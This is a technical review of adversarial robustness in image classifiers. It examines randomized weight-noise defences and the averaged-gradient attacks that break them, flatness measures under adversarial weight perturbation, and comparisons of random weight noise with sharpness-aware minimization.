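Adding noise at test time can hinder an attacker even if the network was trained without it. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) added Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained network, then tested it on adversarial images made using the original weights. The noisy network resisted mild attacks surprisingly well but did worse as the attacks grew stronger. Networks can tolerate more noise if they are trained with it. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a noise level of 0.02 applied only at test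 time reduced a network's accuracy to chance. After training with noise, the network tolerated a level of 0.07, with some loss of clean accuracy.

Suppose an attacker crafts an image x′ᵤ against one draw u, and the network then classifies it with a fresh draw u′. Three average losses are worth distinguishing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u,u'}\,\ell\big(f_{w+u'}(x'_u),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{x'}\mathbb{E}_{u'}\,\ell\big(f_{w+u'}(x'),y\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{u'}\max_{x'}\ell\big(f_{w+u'}(x'),y\big).$$

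The left side is the loss from an attack on a single draw of the noise. The middle is the highest expected loss an attacker can cause without knowing the next draw, so it is the right measure of a defence that keeps its noise at test time. The right side is the expected robust loss that ordinary random weight perturbation minimizes, where the attacker sees each draw before choosing the image.

Only the gap between the middle and the right is a true benefit of hiding the draw. The gap between the left and the middle, which can be large, comes from a weakness of the test, because an attack on one draw follows a very noisy gradient. If the true gradient for a pixel is half as large as the noise, one draw gives the right sign 69% of the time, while the average of 25 draws gives it 99% of the time.

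This averaging is called expectation over transformation. At each attack step, the attacker draws several versions of the network, computes the gradient on each and steps along the mean gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used it against a defence that randomizes images before classifying them. The defence's designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought an attack over many more random choices was computationally impossible. Averaging reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

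The number of draws an evaluation needs depends on the defence. With *Defensive Tensorization* (2021), which randomizes weights in a compressed representation of each layer, using up to 20 draws per step made no significant difference. With *DRIFT* (2025), which defends images with random filters, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by about 19 points at 8/255, and the increase from 10 to 20 accounted for more than 6 of those points. An evaluation should keep adding draws until the accuracy stops falling.

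Averaging also helps attacks that use no gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) adds it to AutoAttack's Square Attack by repeating each query and taking the mean output. This version succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomized defence.

A randomized defence may keep some of its robustness however much the attacker averages over the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) observes that the attacker optimizes against an average but then faces a single new draw of the noise. In its experiments, averaged gradients matched the gradient for a particular draw only slightly better than gradients from another draw did. The remaining robustness depends on fresh, secret noise, so it is little evidence of whether training with noise produced better weights.

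### Parametric Noise Injection under a stronger attack

Rakin and colleagues checked their method for misleading gradients. The method showed none of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step ones, and its accuracy stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps. They concluded that random gradients were not the main source of the gains.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, repeated the test with averaging. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a bound of 2/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 65.4% without noise and 70.3% with learned weight noise. When PGD averaged over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.7%, below that of the network without noise. With a bound of 4/255, the three figures were 50.9%, 60.6% and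 44.5%. Popovic and colleagues also tried several variants, with noise on the weights or on the activations, and all were less accurate than their baselines under averaged PGD, as was a transformer fine-tuned on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Clean accuracy rose with the noise, from 78.1% to 82.0% at the larger bound, so the method seems to have traded some robustness for accuracy. Rakin and colleagues' test with the noise off also suggests this. Their method's apparent gain over plain adversarial training came from the noise interfering with the attack.

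### Random weight sampling

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023) obtained the largest gains from random weights in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*. Their method, Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW), multiplies each value entering a chosen layer by a random number μ + σδ, where δ is fresh Gaussian noise and μ and σ are learned during training. They report these accuracies (%) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

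| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.84 | 56.70 | 52.16 | 47.69 | 0.35 |
| CTRW | 83.69 | 66.49 | 69.48 | 73.56 | 82.45 |

The 26-point gain under AutoAttack is not comparable to AWP's gains, which are all much smaller, because the two evaluations measure different things. In Ma and colleagues' evaluation, the attack uses one draw of δ throughout, and the network then classifies the image with a new draw. This measures the left side of the inequality above. They say they aim to turn an attack with full knowledge of the network into one without it, and none of the attacks they list averages over draws.

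The results suggest that the attacks on CTRW are failing. One-step FGSM lowers CTRW's accuracy more than PGD-20 does, which is one of the warning signs that Parametric Noise Injection did not show. The extra PGD steps probably fit the image more closely to one random draw of the weights, which the network then discards. This would also explain why Ma and colleagues saw no further loss of accuracy when they increased PGD to 100 steps. AutoAttack should be a stronger attack than PGD-20, but CTRW scores four points higher under it.

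The effect of the noise is clearest under DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that just moves the image across the boundary between two classes. A new draw of the noise shifts the boundary slightly, which puts many of the images back on the correct side. CTRW's accuracy under this attack is within 1.3 points of its clean accuracy. Ma and colleagues also trained a version without a minimum noise level, in which σ shrank almost to zero for most positions. It still scored 78% under DeepFool, although its PGD-20 accuracy was only 54.59%.

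That version resembles Rakin and colleagues' finding that training tends to remove noise. To prevent this, CTRW sets a lower bound on the sum of the σ values, high enough to make gradients from different draws dissimilar. An upper bound limits the loss of clean accuracy. CTRW thus sets the noise level for its effect on the attacker's gradients, whereas random weight perturbation would set it for its effect on the trained weights.

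The best version of CTRW randomizes the values that enter the first convolutional layer, so despite its name, it hardly perturbs weights in the usual sense. When Ma and colleagues randomized that layer's filters instead, clean accuracy dropped to 68.11% and PGD-20 accuracy to 55.34%.

No one seems to have independently tested CTRW with averaged gradients. Parametric Noise Injection fell below plain adversarial training, but CTRW might not, since its noise enters at a different point and is much larger. However, first results for randomized defences are often inflated. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined one whose creators had claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and found that their attack had relied on a poor approximation of the gradient.

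A useful re-test would attack CTRW with increasing numbers of noise draws, then test the same network with σ set to zero to see whether training with the noise had improved the network itself. It would also be easy to put the random layer in front of a network trained with AWP, since noise at test time is compatible with using the worst-case direction in training.

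## Flatness measured in trained networks

Wu and colleagues judged flatness by eye, from plots of the robust loss along random directions. Networks are hard to compare from such plots, which also omit the worst-case directions that AWP trains against. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) instead measured flatness in two ways across dozens of adversarially trained networks. Their results are evidence on whether AWP works by flattening the loss surface and, if so, in which directions.

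### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Both measures give the rise in robust loss when the weights change within AWP's layer-relative bound, written here as B_ξ(w), with ξ in place of γ. With ρ now standing for the robust loss on test images, the measures are

$$\text{average-case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{u\in B_\xi(w)}\big[\rho(w+u)\big]-\rho(w)$$

$$\text{worst-case:}\quad \max_{v\in B_\xi(w)}\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)$$

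Lower values mean a flatter surface. Subtracting ρ(w) keeps a network from looking sharp merely because its loss is high everywhere.

For the average case, Stutz and colleagues set ξ = 0.5, drew ten random weight changes and attacked each perturbed network afresh with PGD-20. For the worst case, they set ξ = 0.00075 and ran 20 steps of gradient ascent on the weights and the images together. They did this from ten starting points and kept the worst result. They fitted each weight change to a single batch of 128 images.

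The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, usually with PGD-7. The table lists robust accuracies (%), converted from the reported AutoAttack errors. Stutz and colleagues measured flatness at the last checkpoint and used separate images to choose the best checkpoint.

| Training | Training images, last | Test, last | Test, best | Average-case | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
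| Plain | 89.3 | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AWP, γ = 0.01 | 56.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AWP, γ = 0.001 | 81.7 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 1.44 | 13.82 |
| AutoAugment | 52.1 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0 | 38.8 | 46.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Batch size 8 | 68.6 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 1.55 | 12.27 |
| Constant learning rate | 62.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

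Each accuracy comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so small differences mean little.

AWP at γ = 0.01 made the network much flatter by both measures. AutoAugment, which heavily alters the training images but doesn't perturb the weights, matched AWP's robust accuracy to within three images. Its worst-case value was about a quarter of AWP's, even though AWP trains against worst-case directions. Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find wide regions of low loss, had the lowest average-case value in the paper's main comparison but was about four points less accurate than AWP.

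Across all the networks, test robust loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the average-case flatness measure and 0.54 with the worst-case one. The average-case measure for the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with test robust loss.

### Why random directions seem to predict robustness better

Flatness in random directions predicts the robust loss better than flatness in adversarial directions. This seems at odds with the training results, where AWP works better than random noise.

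The two findings are compatible, because a property can predict robustness without being easy to train for directly. In Wu and colleagues' sweep, noise flattened the surface only at sizes that kept the network from fitting its training data. AWP reached an average-case value of 0.35 without noise. If flatness in random directions is what matters, adversarial perturbations may be a better way to get it than random ones.

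Direction may also explain less of the difference between the correlations than it seems to. Stutz and colleagues point out that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to its radius, which makes networks harder to compare. The average-case relationship was clear at every radius they tried from 0.25 to 1. The worst-case relationship was pronounced at 0.00075, apart from a few outliers including AWP, but became less clear at 0.003 and 0.005.

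It is unclear which of these radii produced the 0.54. The main text gives 0.00075, but the supplement gives 0.003 for tables that list essentially the same values. If 0.003 is correct, the comparison used a radius at which the paper reports a weaker relationship. Both radii are well below the γ = 0.01 used in AWP training, so neither measures flatness over the distance AWP was meant to flatten.

Random variation in the worst-case measure would also lower its correlation. When Stutz and colleagues retrained the plain network, its worst-case value fell from 6.49 to 5.1. But random error would have to account for about 60% of the variation between networks to reduce a true correlation of 0.85 to 0.54. The worst-case values range from about 0.1 to 16, so a shift of 1.4 looks too small for that, though a single rerun is weak evidence.

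The choice of outcome seems to matter more. Stutz and colleagues give correlations for robust loss, not robust accuracy. Their main table lists errors under AutoAttack for 19 training methods. Across those methods, the correlation with error is 0.66 for the average-case measure and 0.69 for the worst-case one, so the advantage of random directions disappears when the outcome is the share of images the network gets wrong.

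### How confidence affects both loss and flatness

Robust loss and robust accuracy can diverge because the loss depends on how confident the network is in its wrong answers. After robust overfitting, the plain network's loss was around 4, above the 2.3 of a uniform guess, because the network was confidently wrong on many attacked images. Reducing its confidence in those answers lowers the loss without correcting any of them.

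A network's confidence also affects its measured flatness. Suppose all of its output scores double. Every image, attacked or not, keeps its predicted class, so robust accuracy under an ideal attack stays the same. But on a confidently misclassified image, the loss is roughly the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so the loss roughly doubles, as does any change in it caused by perturbing the weights. The network now has a higher robust loss and a sharper loss surface, which is enough to produce a correlation between the two even if flatness has no effect on robustness.

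The layer-relative bound doesn't prevent this, because it corrects for the exchange of scale between layers but not for a change in the scale of the outputs.

Label smoothing fits this explanation. It trains the network to make less confident predictions by giving the wrong classes a small share of the target probability. In Stutz and colleagues' runs, it cut the average-case value from 1.21 to 0.65 and the worst-case value from 6.48 to 2.72, while robust accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

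Of the eight published networks that Stutz and colleagues took from RobustBench, one was the flattest by both measures, at 0.08 and 0.07. It classified 85% of clean test images correctly, but its average clean loss of 1.84 corresponds to a probability of only about 16% for the correct class. Its robust accuracy was 54.2%, while the least flat network by the average-case measure, at 0.70, had the best robust accuracy of the eight, 59.2%.

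### Flatness and robust overfitting

In the plain network, both measures rose along with the test robust loss as soon as robust overfitting began, so stopping early produced a flatter network. Stutz and colleagues found the same improvement in flatness for every method that early stopping made more robust.

This explains much of the correlation between networks. The comparison uses last checkpoints, so it mixes networks that overfitted badly with others that hardly overfitted. Across the 19 methods in the main table, error at the best checkpoint has a correlation of −0.02 with average-case flatness at the end of training and 0.12 with worst-case flatness. The measures separate methods that overfit from methods that don't, but they hardly predict which method gives the most robust network when training stops at the best checkpoint.

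A stricter test would measure flatness at the best checkpoints. The eight RobustBench networks come close to this, because their creators all used early stopping. As a group, they were flatter and more robust than Stutz and colleagues' own networks. Within the group, however, sharper networks tended to have lower robust loss (the correlation with average-case sharpness was about −0.8). Eight networks with different architectures and training data can't establish a rule, but these results don't support the idea that flatness distinguishes the best networks from other good ones.

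Wu and colleagues had already compared plain adversarial training, with and without early stopping, to TRADES and two other variants. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss surface and the smallest robust generalization gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it had fitted its training data less well. They concluded that a flatter surface narrows the gap, but improves test accuracy only if training accuracy stays high.

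In Stutz and colleagues' runs, AWP at γ = 0.01 reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 52.1 points to 11.2. Of that 40.9-point drop, 32.4 points came from lower training accuracy and only 8.5 from higher test accuracy. A network trained with a constant learning rate was flat by both measures and fitted far less of its training data, but its test accuracy was no better than the plain network's.

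### Does AWP work by improving average-case flatness?

AWP at γ = 0.01 reduced the average-case value by 71% and the worst-case value by 59%. These figures are consistent with the idea that AWP trains against adversarial directions but helps by flattening the loss surface in random directions.

The results at the smallest perturbation size are evidence against this. At γ = 0.001, AWP produced a sharper network than plain training by both measures, yet robust accuracy at the last checkpoint was 4.1 points higher. Training with batches of eight images had a similar effect. Some of the protection against overfitting evidently comes without any increase in measured flatness.

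Two RobustBench networks, both trained with TRADES but only one with AWP, allow a comparison without late overfitting. The network trained with AWP had a 20% lower average-case value (0.49 against 0.61), a 79% lower worst-case value (0.09 against 0.43), and robust accuracy 2.5 points higher. Here AWP mainly flattened the directions it trains against. This suggests that the large average-case improvement in the ResNet-18 came mostly from preventing overfitting, although different teams trained the two RobustBench networks, so other training details may have contributed to the differences between them.

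With weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight, the worst-case measure again follows robustness better than the average-case measure. Tightening the cap from 0.01 to 0.005 raised robust accuracy from 40.4% to 43.5%. The worst-case value improved from 7.41 to 4.58, while the average-case value worsened from 0.26 to 0.41. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a method needs at least some flatness, either average-case or worst-case. The network trained with batches of eight is hard to reconcile even with this weak requirement.

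To test whether flatness causes AWP's advantage, an experimenter could train pairs of networks with and without AWP, stop both networks in each pair at the same robust accuracy on the training set, and rescale their outputs to the same average confidence before measuring flatness. If the advantage remained in pairs that were equally flat, something other than flatness would have to explain it.

### Larger surveys

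Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, came closest to this kind of matching. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings, including the architecture, training method, early stopping and use of AWP. They compared many proposed measures with the robust generalization gap using the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rank every pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite order.

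For Stutz and colleagues' average-case measure, the correlation was −0.36, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps. The mix of networks probably accounts for part of this. Some were trained only on clean images, and a network with almost no robust accuracy on either training or test images has almost no gap, however sharp its robust loss is. Among networks trained with the same number of attack steps, the average correlation shrank to −0.10. Among networks with similar robust losses on the training images, it was −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so flatness predicted the gap poorly in these networks.

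Kim and colleagues also compared networks whose settings differed only in whether training used AWP. The rank correlation with the gap averaged −0.21 for average-case flatness and 0.08 for two worst-case measures computed on attacked images, one of them independent of weight scale. The standard deviations were about 0.7 and 0.8, so the gap and the measured flatness did not reliably change together when AWP was added. This is the most direct evidence against flatness as the explanation for AWP's benefit.

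Stutz and colleagues studied test robust loss and measured flatness mainly on test images, whereas Kim and colleagues studied the gap and used training images, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Kim and colleagues also found that the average-case measure predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap. They measured robustness with PGD-10, so some of their accuracies may be inflated.

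*Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) accepts that flatness alone correlates poorly with robust generalization and combines the trace of the Hessian with the norms of the weights. Research on clean images has reached similar conclusions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found that none worked in every setting and that average correlations had hidden some of the failures. *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) argues that small changes in training barely affect how well a network generalizes, so a measure of the underlying cause should be as stable. By that standard, a worst-case value that falls by a fifth when the same network is retrained is a reason to doubt the measure.

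### Changing flatness on purpose

Correlations can't show the effect of changing flatness alone. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried to change flatness directly in networks trained on clean images. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, without retraining, and measured the loss along the path of a weak attack.

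Their measure of sharpness for one image is

$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

where W holds the last layer's weights, h is the vector of features entering that layer, and pₖ is the probability given to class k. The sum approaches zero as the network becomes certain of any class, right or wrong. Larger factors made the network more confident and the loss flatter around correctly classified images, until the attack reached a point where the loss shot up.

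This scaling leaves the boundaries between classes in place, so it doesn't affect which images an attack can cause the network to misclassify. The experiment therefore shows that flatness can improve without an improvement in robust accuracy. Walter and colleagues also tracked sharpness as a stronger attack crossed a boundary. Sharpness peaked at the boundary and then fell almost to zero on the far side, where the network misclassified the image with high confidence. They conclude that flatness protects only a small region around each image.

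Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, disputes even their formula for the size of that region. The formula omits the slope of the loss on the grounds that training has reached a minimum, but a minimum only requires the average slope over the training data to be zero. In Opazo's counterexample, three training examples share the input 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, so the loss on each example still has a nonzero slope. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the formula allows. Adversarially trained networks fit many examples poorly, so the slope should matter for them too.

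Opazo also objects to penalizing this measure during training to test whether flatness causes generalization. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer leaves all predictions unchanged but can make the measure arbitrarily large. Two networks that compute the same function can then receive different updates, so the result can't be attributed to flatness alone. Stutz and colleagues' bound has a related weakness, because the added vector can increase the norm of the layer's weights and so permit larger perturbations. In practice the effect may be small, since the gradients of the cross-entropy loss sum to zero across the classes and so don't make the shared vector grow.

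Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, take a more favourable view of flatness. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, with a form of AWP that perturbs sharper layers in more directions. The top Hessian eigenvalue was 1.6 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for a network fine-tuned without attacks, and accuracy under attack was 22.4% instead of 0%. Their method also limits how far the weights can move and aligns the features of clean and attacked images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. An existing adversarial fine-tuning method without AWP had already lowered the eigenvalue to 1.8, so most of the reduction accompanies training on attacked images, whether or not the weights are also perturbed.

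## Comparisons outside adversarial training

Wu and colleagues' sweep does not settle whether random noise is a poor substitute for AWP or their recipe for using it was too simple. Researchers have developed better recipes on clean images, where training needs no input attack and takes less compute. These experiments use SAM as the worst-case method, which takes a single ascent step much as AWP does. Most of them measure accuracy on clean test images.

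### Why large noise slows training

On a normally trained ResNet-18, Li and colleagues needed noise about 100 times as long as an ascent step to raise the training loss equally. Noise that long disturbs training because the gradient at w + u can differ greatly from the gradient at w. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. If each of d weights receives noise with standard deviation σ, the noise has an average squared length of σ²d, so the average squared error in the gradient can be as large as β²σ²d. This quantity appears in Li and colleagues' convergence bound:

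$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\ \le\ (\text{terms that shrink as }T\text{ grows})+2\beta^2\sigma^2 d .$$

The last term does not vanish as the number of training steps T grows. Making the noise vector 100 times as long makes that term 10,000 times as large.

The bound makes random perturbation look somewhat worse than it is. Li and colleagues contrast their proof with proofs for SAM that let the perturbation shrink during training, which removes the constant term. Random perturbation also has a different objective, the average loss around w, and the minimum of that average can be where the original loss has a nonzero gradient. Part of the constant term therefore reflects this difference in objective rather than a failure to converge.

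Small noise may not smooth the loss. The analysis guarantees smoothing only when the noise scale σ exceeds α/β, where α is the steepest slope of the loss.

### Two repairs

To make larger noise usable, Li and colleagues mix in the gradient at the unperturbed weights. Each update uses two batches, B₁ and B₂:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\big[\lambda\nabla L_{B_1}(w+u)+(1-\lambda)\nabla L_{B_2}(w)\big].$$

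With λ = 0.5, noise affects only half of the update. This divides the constant term in the bound by four, so σ can double without increasing that term. The mixture also halves the erratic term Hu, which would cancel if each noise draw were paired with its opposite.

The other repair scales the noise by past gradients. If Gⱼ is a decaying sum of the squared gradients of filter j, each weight in that filter gets noise with variance

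$$\frac{\sigma^2\|w_j\|^2}{\sqrt{1+c\,G_j}},$$

where c is a constant. Filters that have had large gradients get less noise. An ascent step does the reverse, because it moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. This repair makes noise even less like a worst-case shift, so any gain from it probably comes from smoother training.

The table gives clean test accuracy (%). All four noise methods start with little noise and increase it during training.

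| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.10 | 78.10 | 82.51 | 76.62 |
| SAM | 96.56 | 80.48 | 84.68 | 77.15 |
| Noise | 96.01 | 80.21 | 83.67 | 76.77 |
| Noise, scaled | 96.30 | 80.71 | 83.96 | 77.02 |
| Noise, mixed | 96.58 | 81.18 | 84.37 | 77.82 |
| Noise, both repairs | 96.68 | 81.38 | 84.62 | 78.04 |

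Plain noise gives most of SAM's gain on the ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, about half of it on the Wide ResNet, and no gain on CIFAR-10. With both repairs, noise matches SAM on the Wide ResNet and beats it by 0.9 points on both the ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet results have no error bars, but a related paper that trained the same network three times per method found standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.16 points. If the variation is similar here, plain noise's 0.15-point gain on ImageNet could be chance, but repaired noise's advantage over SAM is too large to be.

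Mixed noise uses twice as many images per update as SAM, an advantage unrelated to the noise itself. Both methods compute two gradients, but mixed noise computes them on different batches. When Li and colleagues used the same batch for both gradients on CIFAR-100, accuracy with both repairs fell only from 81.38% to 81.14%, still above SAM. The extra images may matter more on ImageNet because, as Li and colleagues point out, networks trained there for 90 epochs are usually undertrained. Their ImageNet comparison doesn't include plain training with twice as many images per update, which would show how much the extra images help.

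The noise in these runs is large. At σ = 0.01, the value for plain noise on CIFAR, its relative size is 0.24 in a ResNet-18's 64-channel layers and 0.68 in its 512-channel layers. The mixed runs used σ = 0.015, which reaches a relative size of 1. In Wu and colleagues' sweep, noise with a relative size of 0.6 damaged adversarial training. Clean training may tolerate more noise. The gradual increase in noise and its uneven spread across layers may also help, and Wu and colleagues don't seem to have tried either.

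Li and colleagues also compared the loss surfaces of the trained networks. Networks trained with plain or scaled noise had flatter surfaces along random directions than those trained with SAM, but larger top Hessian eigenvalues and lower accuracy. This fits the theory that noise reduces the trace of the Hessian while full-batch SAM reduces its top eigenvalue. Noise with both repairs fits the theory less well, because its top eigenvalue was lower than SAM's.

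### Networks that run with noisy weights

Jacobson and colleagues asked which method best prepares a network for noise in its weights. Analog chips can store each weight as the conductance of a memory device, but the conductance is never set exactly right, so the network always runs on slightly wrong weights. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with SAM or random noise, then added Gaussian noise to the weights at test time, scaled by the largest weight in each filter. The table shows test accuracy (%) for the best training setting at each level of test noise.

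| Test noise | Plain | Best random noise | Best SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 78.96 | 81.15 |
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.65 | 79.12 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.26 | 76.82 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 71.04 | 66.51 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 61.36 | 53.61 |

SAM performs better than training with random noise when the test noise is small, but much worse when it is large. The same pattern held for deeper and wider networks, and for test noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. A ResNet-50 trained with SAM scored 1.5 points higher than one trained with random noise at a test noise of 0.02, and more than 10 points lower at 0.07.

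SAM's advantage at low noise probably comes from its better accuracy without any noise. At high noise, random perturbation did better when the training noise was slightly larger than the test noise than when the two matched exactly. At a test noise of 0.05, training with 0.05 gave 70.43% accuracy and training with 0.06 gave 71.04%. At 0.07, the best training noise was 0.08, the largest value tried, so still larger noise might have done better. At 0.02, training with 0.02 and 0.05 gave nearly the same accuracy (77.64% and 77.65%).

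Random perturbation slightly lowered accuracy here when tested without noise, whereas Li and colleagues gained two points from it with the same architecture and dataset. The training recipes differ in several ways, including data augmentation, weight decay, label smoothing and Li and colleagues' gradual increase in noise. The random-noise baseline's performance evidently depends a great deal on the training recipe.

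### Vanishing gradients and gradual increases

The best SAM radius stayed at 0.2 or 0.3 as the test noise grew, and a radius of 0.8 cut accuracy without test noise to 72.34%, seven points below plain training. Jacobson and colleagues trace this to a vanishing gradient. They found that the gradient at the shifted weights, which updates the network, was much smaller under SAM than under random noise. The weights also moved a much shorter total distance during training.

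Their explanation is that SAM's perturbation raises the loss steeply, so the updates quickly push the network toward flatter regions. Gradients are small there, and training stalls before reaching a low loss. Random noise raises the loss more gently, even when the noise is large, so it causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

If early perturbations cause the stall, starting with small ones should prevent it. Jacobson and colleagues increased the perturbation from zero to a maximum and then held it there. Their better schedule for random noise increases σ in proportion to the number of training steps. At a test noise of 0.07, gradually increasing the perturbation raised accuracy from 61.36% to 65.27% for random noise and from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM. At a test noise of 0.02, the gains were only 0.6 points for random noise and 0.4 for SAM. The best maximum radius for SAM rose to 1.0, which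 would have ruined training if used from the start. SAM did best when it reached its maximum after about a quarter of training, while random noise needed more than half.

An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion also suggests that early perturbations contribute little. They switched between SAM and ordinary training partway through 1,000-epoch runs. On CIFAR-100, networks that used SAM only at the start, for up to 70% of training, did no better than one that never used it. Using SAM only for about the last 10%, with a larger radius, clearly improved accuracy. In adversarial training, the loss-thresholded method already works somewhat like a gradual schedule because it perturbs the weights little early on, whereas AWP's perturbation normally has the same relative size throughout.

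Late in training, accuracy under test noise peaked and then declined with SAM or small random noise, much as robust accuracy does in robust overfitting. With large random noise, it rose until training converged and then stayed level. Jacobson and colleagues found that the gradient at SAM's shifted weights kept a substantial component along the ordinary gradient, so training continued to move toward the solution that plain training would find. With random noise, the two gradients were almost perpendicular by the end of training. This is a point in favor of random noise, but it concerns overfitting to clean weights, and Jacobson and colleagues didn't attack the inputs.

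Jacobson and colleagues checked their results in a simulator of two kinds of analog memory: SONOS flash, which has small errors, and resistive memory (RRAM), whose errors are about ten times as large. SAM was most accurate on SONOS, at 80.28% with a constant radius and 80.84% with the gradual schedule. Random noise was most accurate on RRAM, at 73.96% with constant noise and 74.33% with the gradual schedule, compared with 68.42% for the best SAM network and 65.61% for plain training. The gradual schedule improved the better method on each device, but it lowered SAM's accuracy on RRAM to 66.16%. They report that both methods beat plain training on the simulated hardware, but on SONOS every network trained with random noise scored below plain training's 79.31%.

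### Taking the ascent direction apart

An ascent step follows the gradient of one batch. Part of this gradient is common to the whole training set, and the rest is specific to the batch. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, separated the two on clean images. Write g for the gradient over the full training set and g_B for the gradient on batch B. Then

$$g_B=a\,g+s,$$

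where a g is the part of g_B that lies along g, and s is perpendicular to g. They trained networks with a shift along either part alone, rescaled to SAM's usual length.

Using only the shared part made networks worse than ordinary SAM, and in several cases worse than training without any perturbation. Using only s worked slightly better than ordinary SAM. Computing the ascent step on a larger batch, up to ten times the size of the update batch, brings the step closer to the full gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell gradually as this larger batch grew.

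The paper calls s "stochastic gradient noise", but s is quite different from random weight noise. A shift of length r along s raises the loss on batch B by about r‖s‖, so it is still an attack on that batch, but to first order it leaves the loss on the full training set unchanged. Gaussian noise has no such relation to the batch.

Most of SAM's benefit disappeared when Li, Zhou and colleagues computed the ascent step on one random batch and the update on another, even though the weight shift was as long as before and still pointed uphill for some images. Li and colleagues found the same with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where using a different batch reduced SAM's accuracy from 80.48% to 78.30%, against 78.10% for plain training. The "full-batch" version of SAM that barely helped in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison was in practice the same experiment, because its ascent step also used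 a different batch from the update.

A short calculation explains the size of the drop. Suppose the ascent step has length r and uses batch B′, whose gradient g_B′ is the mean gradient g plus a perpendicular part. The step then raises the loss on an independent batch B by r‖g‖²/‖g_B′‖ on average. If g is a tenth as long as g_B′, this is only a hundredth of the increase on B′. For the images used in the update, the shift therefore acts much like random noise of the same length, which has no effect.

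These experiments suggest that SAM helps by making the loss on particular images less sensitive to the weight changes that harm those images most, rather than by using directions that are steep for the whole training set. Random noise, however large, can't be targeted at particular images. This explanation also agrees with the theory that small-batch SAM penalizes how much gradients vary between examples. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) proves a faster guaranteed decrease in the Hessian's trace for perturbations along gradients than for random smoothing.

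The perturbation doesn't have to be in the worst available direction, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared SAM's single ascent step with a 100-step search, which in one case raised the loss about ten times as much. Yet training with ten steps instead of one did not noticeably improve the results. On CIFAR-10, the only change was that the best radius halved, from 0.1 to 0.05. Wu and colleagues' ablation left open whether a search that finds a higher loss also makes AWP training better, and for clean images these results show that it need not.

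Friendly SAM turns the decomposition into a practical method. Computing the full gradient at every step takes too much computation, so it subtracts a running average of recent batch gradients from the current one. For several networks, the average worked best with a decay factor of 0.6, which gives most of the weight to the last two or three batches. An average over so few batches is a poor estimate of the full gradient, so the shift moves the weights uphill on the current batch's loss and roughly downhill on the loss of the few batches before it.

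At the usual radius, Friendly SAM improves only slightly on SAM, raising accuracy from 80.88% to 81.29% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and from 77.14% to 77.35% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It helps more when the radius is too large. At twice the best radius on CIFAR-100, SAM fell to 78.83%, while Friendly SAM reached 80.30%. Much of the damage from an oversized ascent step therefore seems to come from the shared part of the gradient. AWP also lowers test accuracy when γ is too large, so removing the shared part might widen the useful range of γ.

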